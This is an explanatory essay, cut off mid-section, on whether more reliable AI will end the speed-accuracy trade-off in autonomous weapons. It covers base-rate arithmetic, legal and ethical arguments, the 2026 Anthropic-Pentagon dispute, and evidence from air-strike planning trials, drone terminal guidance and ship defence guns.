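# Will more reliable AI end the trade-off between speed and accuracy in weapons?

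## What do speed, accuracy and reliability mean for a weapon?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires with no operator input during the engagement. Older systems mostly target missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects that to change because machine-learning software can recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

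Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries partly because software can go from a sensor reading to an attack in less time than a person needs to study a screen. A standard objection, called the reliability objection, is that these weapons should not control attacks because they make too many errors, or errors that are too hard to predict. Some people reply that this objection is temporary and that machines will eventually be both faster and more accurate than humans. Speed, accuracy and reliability can each mean several things in this debate, and an answer that works for one meaning can fail for another.

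### Which weapons count as autonomous

Autonomous weapons have no binding international definition. A United Nations expert group adopted a working characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The November talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. National wording also varies. The Pentagon's definition covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets on their own, while a bill now before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, uses "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, the "or" makes the bill's wording cover far more weapons.

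A commander might send a drone to hunt military trucks on a road that civilians also use. Under the expert group's characterisation, the drone is autonomous if the commander enters a category, military trucks, and the drone finds its own examples along the road. It falls outside the characterisation if it attacks a particular convoy that the commander has picked out. The group's chair drew this distinction in September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, and added that the test is what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended.

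People still do much of the work when a weapon is autonomous. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), humans choose the category of target, build the profile that the software matches against, and set the confidence level that a match must reach, while the machine picks the individual object.

### Four tasks in one attack

Military doctrine treats an attack as a chain of steps. NATO's sequence for fleeting targets, for example, is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. For the truck-hunting drone, the chain simplifies to four tasks: reaching the right stretch of road, recognising a military truck, deciding whether to attack it, and hitting it.

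Existing weapons show how separate these tasks can be. Some missiles fly to coordinates that an operator entered before launch. They can be very accurate, but they cannot select a target, as Sari notes, and would strike a school bus parked on those coordinates as precisely as a truck. Other weapons have terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target, usually one a person has chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead. They could keep chasing a selected target after losing their data link, but a human operator did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive.

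The same analysis covers two cases in which the machine did more of the work. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing radio contact and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets, but operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets without help, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack.

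Improving one task can therefore leave the others unchanged, and it can even make their failures more harmful. Suppose the truck-hunting drone wrongly targets ten civilian vehicles in a month and hits half of what it aims at, so it strikes five of them. If engineers raise the hit rate to nine in ten and change nothing else, it strikes nine.

Software can also identify a vehicle perfectly and still attack something the law protects, because a vehicle's appearance does not settle whether it is a lawful target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to carry troops for a while, but that returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships,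 partly because their status is much less likely to change in this way.

### Accuracy, reliability and assurance

Accuracy is the share of decisions or shots that are right under stated conditions. Suppose the drone's developers film 1,000 vehicles on a dry road in summer and the recognition software labels 980 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 98% for that road, that season and that mix of traffic.

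Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended across the conditions it will meet, including hostile and unfamiliar ones. In winter, snow blurs the outlines of the trucks, drivers cover them with tarpaulins, and the enemy parks plywood decoys by the road. If the software now labels only 700 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, the drone is unreliable, even though the summer figure is still correct for summer conditions.

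Reliability also depends on who is using the weapon and for what. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood criticises the habit of treating it as a yes-or-no property of the machine alone. A crew that knows its drone confuses fire engines with army lorries can keep it away from roads near a fire station, so the same drone is more reliable with that crew than with one that doesn't know. Wood concludes that the useful comparison is between people with conventional weapons and people with autonomous ones. This is better than comparing a machine alone with a human alone, but it makes reliability harder to measure because the tests have to include the crew.

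Assurance is evidence, available before use, that a system is reliable enough. The drone might work well in snow, but if nobody has tried it there, the commander has no assurance that it will. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required plans for tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. It also required stronger evidence for weapons that could do more harm in an unintended attack. The ICRC likewise supports requiring weapons to be tested in "realistic and variable operational environments" and to be adequately predictable and reliable at each step of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

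Assurance can also become outdated. The U.S. Senate bill would require the Pentagon to keep monitoring each system and identify when a change in its design or where it operates calls for new tests. After a software update or a move to a different front, the truck-hunting drone's excellent test record could no longer reflect how it performs.

### Misses, misidentifications and rare targets

The drone can make two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. In a miss, it fails to hit a valid target, either because the software did not recognise the truck or because the drone dived and landed in a ditch. In a misidentification, it treats a civilian, a friendly unit or a decoy as a valid target. The Lieber Institute piece points out that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets is not enough to determine whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream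 van.

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. If the drone's designers demand a closer match before it attacks, it will hit fewer bakery vans but let more army trucks go by. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area looking for enemy radars, breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, according to the Lieber Institute piece. Its designers accepted that it would sometimes miss. The attacker is the main loser from a miss, which wastes a drone or an opportunity, while a misidentification harms the people in the bakery van. Two weapons with the same overall accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

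The number of misidentifications depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose the recogniser correctly identifies 99% of hostile vehicles and 99% of civilian ones, and 1 in 100 vehicles on the road is hostile. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are civilian. The recogniser correctly flags 99 of the hostile vehicles and mistakenly flags 1% of the civilian ones, which is also 99. Half of the 198 vehicles it flags are therefore civilian.

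In general, let p be the share of traffic that is hostile, r the share of hostile vehicles that the recogniser flags, and f the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are wrong is then f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]. With r at 99% and f at 1%, the result swings widely with the traffic:

| Hostile share of traffic | Hostile vehicles flagged, per 10,000 on the road | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
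|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

The software is the same in every row. On the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, a broken recogniser that never flagged anything would also score 99%, because it would be right on the 9,900 civilian vehicles in every 10,000. For only 1 in 20 flags on that road to be wrong, the software's error rate on civilian vehicles would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

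This arithmetic also helps explain why a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. A gun that fires at fast objects closing on a warship far out at sea works near the top of the table, where almost everything that looks like a target is one. The truck-hunting drone works much further down. A commander can improve the drone's odds without changing its software, for instance by sending it only to a road the army has closed to civilians.

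### Why a quicker decision usually rests on less evidence

Speed here means decision time, the interval between the first sensor contact with an object and the commitment to attack it, rather than how fast the weapon flies or its processor runs. Automation can shorten the time spent processing what the sensors have already collected, and can remove any time spent waiting for a person to approve the attack. New evidence arrives during the rest of the interval, and a faster processor does not make it arrive sooner.

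At two kilometres, a truck may be a smudge on a drone's camera. As the drone gets closer, the truck's outline becomes clear, then perhaps its markings, its load, and whether the people climbing out of it are armed. A drone that commits to an attack while the truck is still a smudge does so without these details. Human staffs face the same problem when targets appear at short notice. Sari cites American doctrine that such targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail before execution".

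Suppose the drone in the road example takes a second image of each of its 198 flagged vehicles, and the errors in that image are independent of those in the first. The recogniser again clears 99% of the civilian vehicles, leaving about 1, and keeps 98 of the 99 hostile ones. The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian falls from half to about 1%, but the second look takes a few seconds and misses one more hostile vehicle.

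More time usually brings better evidence, but the gain can be small, depending on what the sensors can pick up in that time. If a drone photographs a truck twice from the same angle, with the same tarpaulin in the way, the second image may lead to the same mistake as the first. Evidence also goes out of date, since a truck that was carrying soldiers can drop them off. Waiting is risky too, because the truck may reach tree cover or its crew may shoot the drone down.

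### Two readings of "ending the trade-off"

The claim that better AI will end the trade-off between speed and accuracy could mean two things. It could mean that machines will be both faster and more accurate than people, so handing an attack over to a machine will no longer mean accepting more errors in return for speed. It could also mean that whoever sets up the weapon will no longer have to choose between speed and accuracy, because its fastest decision will also be its most accurate.

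Neither reading implies the other. Suppose soldiers watching the drone's video classify 90% of vehicles correctly after ten seconds, while the software gets 95% right after one second and 99% after ten. The first reading is true, because the software is both faster and more accurate than the soldiers. The second is false, because letting the drone act after one second instead of ten means five times as many errors. Now suppose cruder software gets 80% right however long it watches. Waiting doesn't improve its accuracy, so there is no trade-off and the second reading is true. The first is false, because the soldiers are more accurate.

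A decision-maker's speed–accuracy curve shows the best accuracy it can reach at each decision time. The first reading is that the machine's curve is above the human one, and the second is that the machine's curve is flat, meaning that more time would not make it more accurate. A trial that compares software with soldiers can support only the first reading. To test the second, researchers would have to give the same software different amounts of time and count its errors at each.

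## Why might the reliability objection be only temporary?

People who call the reliability objection temporary usually accept that autonomous weapons make too many mistakes at present. They predict that this will change, and their argument has four premises:

1. Machines already act faster than people.
2. Machines are becoming more accurate, and people are not.
3. Machines will therefore overtake people on accuracy as well as speed.
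4. Once that happens, holding machines back will cost lives and lose battles.

If all four hold, the reliability objection will eventually no longer apply. The argument requires machines to become more accurate than humans at any given speed, but they can still lose accuracy as they act faster.

The disagreements start with accuracy, since critics rarely dispute the first premise. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, at least 30 countries had defensive systems by 2015 that could fire on their own under human supervision, because swarms of aircraft and missiles arrive too fast for people to handle one by one.

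### Frightened, tired and biased soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually do better than human soldiers. If a figure walks towards a checkpoint at night, a soldier may shoot early for fear of being killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire and move closer to gather evidence, even at the risk of being shot. It also doesn't get tired, panic or seek revenge. Arkin did not claim that robots could already do better than soldiers, and he later supported a moratorium on using them until they could.

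Arkin's robot is more accurate than a frightened soldier partly because it can wait longer before acting. A commander who buys the robot for its speed loses some of that advantage.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller reaches a similar conclusion from psychology in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Real soldiers have biases, physical limits and strong emotions, which distort their decisions most when they are in danger. One such bias is base-rate bias, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging a single case. A soldier with this bias would trust a recogniser that is right 99% of the time, even on a road where half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Heller notes that training in statistics has helped people with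 simple tasks, but researchers have not fully tested it in complex settings. Since sensors and AI are improving quickly, he thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

There is good evidence that soldiers make systematic errors, but their accuracy isn't necessarily fixed, because they can use the same software as it improves. Defense One argued for such teams in 2015 by pointing to "centaur chess", in which people working with programs were more likely to win than people or programs alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, which weakens the example. But they took years to get that strong, and until then the fair comparison was between a program alone and a person using one.

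Machines can also make people less accurate. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite reporting on Project Maven, an American programme in which software proposes targets and a person approves them. Operators could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If software outperformed people working at that rate, the rate would be part of the reason.

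### How good is the evidence for the machines?

In their article replying to Heller, Schwarz and Renic examine where his accuracy figures came from. A figure of 94.78% for object recognition came from Malong Technologies' marketing material. Another, of "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for PatScan, a product for finding concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

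Even if both figures are correct, they would not be reassuring in a weapon, because armed people are rare in most crowds, as hostile vehicles are on most roads. If 1 person in 100 is armed, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, about 84% of the people it flags as armed are unarmed. A mall guard can catch these errors by looking in a bag, but a weapon that fires on each flag would fire on all of these unarmed people.

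This criticism weakens the evidence for the second premise more than the premise itself. Schwarz and Renic expect more data and better hardware to fix some of the faults they describe. They object to applying results from narrow tests to war, because developers often build and test these systems on small samples, some of them synthetic or unsuitable. Sales material is a weak basis for claiming that machines match people, and experiments that give both the same task are a better one.

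### Does rising accuracy mean machines will overtake people?

The third premise doesn't follow from the second. Suppose soldiers classify 92% of vehicles correctly, while the software in a truck-hunting drone improves each year from 70% to 80%, then to 85%, then to 87.5%, halving its distance from 90% each time. The software would keep improving but never match the soldiers. A ceiling like this could exist if the hardest cases depend on something the software cannot learn from its data, such as what the people in a truck intend to do.

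In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch, which wants a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, expected sensors and processing to improve. But it argued that these improvements may not be enough, because telling an active fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, also requires judging intention from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Copying that judgment is hard, and "it is not credible to assume a solution will be found". Human Rights Watch therefore accepts much of the second premise but denies the third.

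It describes proportionality, the legal requirement to weigh the civilian harm expected from an attack against the expected military advantage, as an even harder problem. Software might estimate how many civilians are near a truck, but the military value of destroying the truck depends on the rest of the battle, and programmers cannot anticipate every situation in which software would have to assess that value.

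Heller takes the opposite view of what the law demands. He writes that identifying combatants and recognising surrender "involve little more than object recognition". If he is right, better cameras and more training data should eventually be enough, though they may not be if Human Rights Watch is right.

The answer probably depends on the target. Whether something is a tank doesn't depend on what its crew is thinking, so Heller's description fits tanks well. But a man who raises his arms in a doorway might be surrendering, waving to a neighbour or lifting a rifle. According to research cited by Schwarz and Renic, software struggles with such scenes because people perform the same action in different ways, different actions can look alike, and there are too few recordings of violence to train on. These difficulties are serious, but none of them proves that reliability has a ceiling.

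One of Human Rights Watch's arguments in 2016 was that machines have to be "programmed in advance" and so cannot understand behaviour that nobody foresaw. That argument is now weaker, because modern recognition software learns from examples and can often handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule. The software may still fail to read intentions in a war, but the need for advance programming is no longer a reason to think it must fail.

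Schwarz and Renic are more cautious. They call the belief that machines will one day outperform humans morally in battle "an article of faith", and say it is an open question whether the remaining faults can be fixed. That is an equally good reason to reject Heller's "only a matter of time" and to doubt Human Rights Watch's claim that success is highly unlikely.

Machines could also become more reliable than people in some settings long before others. Some defenders of autonomous weapons suggest using them only where there are few civilians, such as in deserts, under the sea or against incoming rockets. Human Rights Watch replies that armies don't keep to such limits. Supporters of cluster munitions used to describe lawful attacks on isolated military targets in the desert, but armed forces then used the weapons widely in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Better software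 would not resolve this concern, which is about the people who decide where to send the weapons.

### What would holding machines back cost?

The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, an essay by the military researcher T. X. Hammes, focuses on the fourth premise. Hammes accepts that the United States was right not to use autonomous weapons during its decades of drone campaigns. Analysts then had days or weeks to study a single target, and senior officers usually consulted lawyers before deciding. He thinks the war in Ukraine has changed the problem. Both sides fly hundreds of drones at a time and jam each other's radio links. Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for delivery in 2023 and had trained 10,000 pilots. An autonomous drone needs no link to a pilot, and Hammes thinks autonomy is the only practical way to use thousands of drones at once. He concludes that fighting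 a major war without it would cause many deaths and might lose the war.

Hammes's argument would hold even if machines never became more reliable than people. When jamming cuts the radio link, the commander has to choose between an autonomous drone and no drone. The autonomous one may be worth sending even if a pilot with a working link would make far fewer errors. This is a reason to tolerate unreliable weapons in an emergency, not a reason to expect reliable ones. Hammes gives no error rates. The closest he comes is to assume that mines that try to tell combatants from noncombatants are less likely to hurt noncombatants than mines that don't.

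A Defense One article challenged the fourth premise on different grounds. A weapon that performs better than people most of the time will still sometimes fail, perhaps in ways that no person would. The article gives the hypothetical example of self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, when a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remain. It also cites the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed their pilots. The Patriot's operators could reach the system and switch it off, but they might be unable to do so with a distant weapon that had lost contact.

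The number of failures that happen together matters as much as the average number. Suppose 100 human crews each make one attack decision a day and misidentify the target 5% of the time, independently of one another. They average five errors a day and make more than ten on only about one day in a hundred. Suppose 100 identical drones then replace them and make no errors on 98 days out of 100. On the other two days, low sun on a wet road triggers the same fault in every drone, and all 100 attack the wrong vehicle. That is a catastrophe, even though the drones average only two errors a day, fewer than half as many as the crews.

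Copies of a system that share a flaw can all make the same mistake at once. Because of these correlated errors, a system that is more accurate than people isn't necessarily safer. Better performance could still answer this objection, but the system would have to improve in the worst cases, not just on average.

### Anthropic's "today" and the Pentagon's reply

In February 2026 this argument became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical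 for our national defense", but that "today, frontier AI systems" (the most capable general-purpose models) "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these AI systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei's reliability objection applies only to AI "today". He allows that machines may become good enough and that the country may then need them. His objection to mass surveillance would remain even if AI became more reliable. He calls such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and he thinks more powerful AI makes it worse because such AI can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

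Amodei did not specify an error rate or a test that would satisfy him, so it is hard to say when his objection would lapse. He also wrote that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that "don't exist today", and that without oversight they cannot match the critical judgment of professional troops. A more accurate model would not, on its own, provide that oversight or those guardrails. Amodei also rates soldiers much more highly than Heller does, so the two would set different standards for a machine to beat.

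The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was more about which uses would be allowed in the future than about current use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon mostly replied that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. At a meeting two days before Amodei's statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January, Hegseth's AI strategy had already required contracts to allow "any lawful use". After the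 statement, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Nolan's *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026).

The Pentagon also said that it had no intention of removing humans from targeting decisions, but its policy still allows autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can meet that requirement by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

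President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The courts have since split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

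The Pentagon made its own reliability argument in the Washington case. Hegseth warned that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, and the majority took the danger seriously. Lin, by contrast, treated the usage terms as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing once the military was running the model. Neither court decided whether frontier AI is reliable enough to control weapons. Lin ruled on retaliation, procedure and the limits of Hegseth's legal powers, and the Washington majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job.

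### Objections that better performance cannot answer

Some opponents of autonomous weapons had already warned against relying on a "not yet" argument. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners not to lead with the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. They agreed that this is true of current and foreseeable machines. In their view, who counts as a civilian depends too much on context for software to capture, whether engineers write the rules or train a model on data.

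Earlier campaigns won bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions by stressing that these weapons kill civilians and soldiers alike. Rosert and Sauer think the same message is riskier against a weapon whose software could improve. It has a "possible expiration date", and it draws campaigners into speculative arguments about future technology. It could lead to rules that confine the weapons to places such as the high seas, instead of the full ban campaigners want. The message also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe, which Rosert and Sauer reject.

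They would put human dignity first. In their view, a machine that kills someone treats that person as a data point, however accurate the machine is and whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian. On the separate issue of responsibility, Human Rights Watch argues that the law often could not hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, while the Atlantic Council essay replies that commanders and operators would remain responsible. Lower error rates would not settle either dispute. Heller himself is more persuaded by the objection that, by reducing casualties, such weapons could make it easier for democratic states to go to war. Better performance would strengthen that objection.

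## Where are machines already both faster and more accurate than people?

Machines are already faster and more accurate than people at some military jobs. The best evidence comes from planning air strikes in simulations, steering drones into targets their operators have picked, and shooting down missiles close to a ship. None of these jobs required the machine to tell a fighter from a civilian.

### Planning air strikes

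In 2025 the United States Air Force ran a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and a team of military programmers built planning software, and the Air Force compared the software's output with that of human crews.

At DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, software had to choose the best available weapon to destroy a target that somebody had already identified. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, it answered in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as crews working without it, and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than a crew could check.

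Major General Robert Claude told a conference that human staff took about 16 minutes to write three battle plans, while AI software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He expected later versions to make fewer mistakes but wanted people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

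Per plan, the software was 400 times as fast as the staff, but checking takes up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three. Checking only three takes six minutes, which still saves ten minutes. Checking also takes longer when the errors are subtle.

In September 2025, DASH-3 gave crews from the United States, Canada and Britain the broader task of writing complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. In an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, says that the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans passed.

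This is stronger evidence than DASH-2 because the best tool was both faster and much more accurate than the crews. Both sides also worked from the same briefing, about 20 pages of orders and weapons data. But Ohlund described several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The Air Force had chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force deliberately put them under pressure and gave them an hour to solve the problems, on unfamiliar networks with unclassified stand-ins for the real data. They often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, whereas the best tools retained all of it. The 48%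 therefore measures how people perform when overloaded with new material, and they would probably do better on the strikes they plan every week.

The software had no military training either, but the company behind the 97% result had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. A staff officer in a real war might not have time to do that.

The 97% also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human crews in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Testers would also choose the tool beforehand and score it on new problems, because a tool picked for its high score may owe part of that score to luck.

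The DASH-3 simulation could not fully model weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The result therefore does not show that developers had fixed the kind of weather error that Claude described after DASH-2. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, but he said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that crews can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and an error at any step spoiled the plan, only about 67% of plans would be usable. Human checks between steps could catch some errors but would take time.

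In May 2026, the Air Force began linking steps in an experiment called MASH. Tools from different companies suggested actions against a target, matched weapons to those actions and wrote the courses of action. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one air battle manager said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way. Neither article gives an accuracy figure.

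Another DASH round, in July 2026, used more ambiguous problems that had no perfect answer. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes the aims and the software but gives no results for speed or accuracy, so the 2025 figures remain the best evidence from the series.

### Steering a drone into its target

Ukraine's most common attack drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that about 10 to 20% of their attacks succeed without terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone on its final approach, and about 70 to 80% succeed with it. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the paper.

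With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target on the screen and locks the software onto it for the final approach. The last few hundred metres are often the hardest part for the pilot. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within 200 to 300 metres. The software can lock on from outside that range and doesn't need a radio link afterwards.

It also removes the delay between the drone and the pilot, which can reach two or three seconds. A truck going 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. Onboard software is more accurate in this task partly because it is fast enough to react to the truck's current position.

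CSIS reports that very skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so the software would roughly double their success rate. The gain for an average pilot is much larger, which is useful to an army short of experienced people. But the software's advantage over human experts is smaller than in the headline comparison.

These figures are estimates from interviews rather than results from a controlled trial. CSIS says several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. The companies had a product to sell, but the soldiers had less reason to exaggerate. Units might also have saved guided drones for easier or more important targets, which would distort the comparison.

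Claims about particular products rely even more heavily on information from their makers. For example, CSIS's case study of ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, describes software that locks onto targets from a kilometre away, strikes within about 90 centimetres and follows vehicles at up to 64 kilometres an hour. More generally, CSIS found that guided drones could usually hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its most vulnerable point.

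The evidence is from about the end of 2024 or earlier. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. Success rates could fall as guided drones become common and Russian forces adapt to them.

Even if the figures are right, they measure only the chance of hitting a target that a person chose, not how often the choice was correct. If a pilot locks onto a civilian truck by mistake, better guidance only makes the drone more likely to hit it.

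Some of the same drones also carry recognition software. CSIS reports that the software's range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A longer range gives the pilot more time to choose but doesn't show how often the software is right. ZIR's software, for instance, is supposed to distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, but the case study gives no error rate for any of them.

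### Shooting down missiles

Automatic close-in defences such as the Phalanx gun have the clearest speed advantage over people. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. A sailor would have to notice it, decide it was hostile, aim and hit it in that time. No human gunner could do all this carefully so quickly, so the machine only needs to be more accurate than a rushed gunner.

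Incoming missiles are also unusually easy for the gun to recognize. Radar measures an object's speed and direction directly, so the software doesn't have to interpret a picture. Very few things other than missiles fly fast and straight at a warship, and the open sea has none of the buildings, trees and traffic that make a road confusing. The Phalanx uses radar to track both the missile and its own bullets, and corrects its aim while firing.

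The crew know where their own ship is, can warn friendly aircraft to stay clear, and can switch the gun to automatic only when they expect an attack. They can also stop it if something goes wrong. A drone searching for trucks far behind enemy lines has few of these safeguards.

These defences have worked in combat. In January 2024 Houthi forces fired a cruise missile from Yemen, and the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot it down about a mile from the ship, according to American officials. But one interception can't establish a success rate, and these guns make mistakes even at sea. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material used as a decoy. The Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at the chaff, and a few of the bullets hit the Missouri.

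Missile defence gets harder when there are more aircraft in the sky. The Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, protects much larger areas that friendly pilots also have to cross. It too can react faster than a person, but speed is less useful when the object on the radar might be friendly.

### What the successes have in common

In all of these cases, something had settled what the target was before the machine did the work that it did well.

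| Task | Machine | People | What settled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a weapon, DASH-2 | Under 10 seconds, about as accurate as people | About 16 minutes for three plans | The exercise |
| Writing a plan, DASH-3 | Up to 90% faster, 97% valid for the best tool | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | The exercise |
| Hitting a target with a small drone | 70–80% success | 10–20%, or 30–50% for very skilled pilots | The pilot |
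| Stopping a missile near a ship | Reacts within seconds | Usually too slow | Its speed and course |

The machines also did better because they avoided a particular human limit. The planners forgot parts of a long briefing, the drone pilots lost their radio links, and a ship's gunners could not react in time. A machine without such a limit can do much better than people, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. People are less obviously handicapped when they can clearly see a man in a doorway and must judge whether he is surrendering.

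Success was also easy to recognise. A drone either hits the truck or doesn't, and an officer can check a plan against the fuel tables. Developers can use this feedback to find and correct errors. Feedback on misidentifications may come weeks later or never, particularly if the strike destroys the evidence and nobody investigates.

These common features support a limited version of the optimistic reply. Machines can already be both faster and more accurate than people when the task is narrowly defined and the target is known or unmistakable. Supporters need evidence that reliability is also improving on harder tasks before they can extend the reply to them.

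### How fast is reliability improving?

The most detailed measurements are of AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to mid-2026, and found that accuracy had risen quickly but reliability had improved only a little.

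They treated reliability as separate from accuracy and divided it into four parts:

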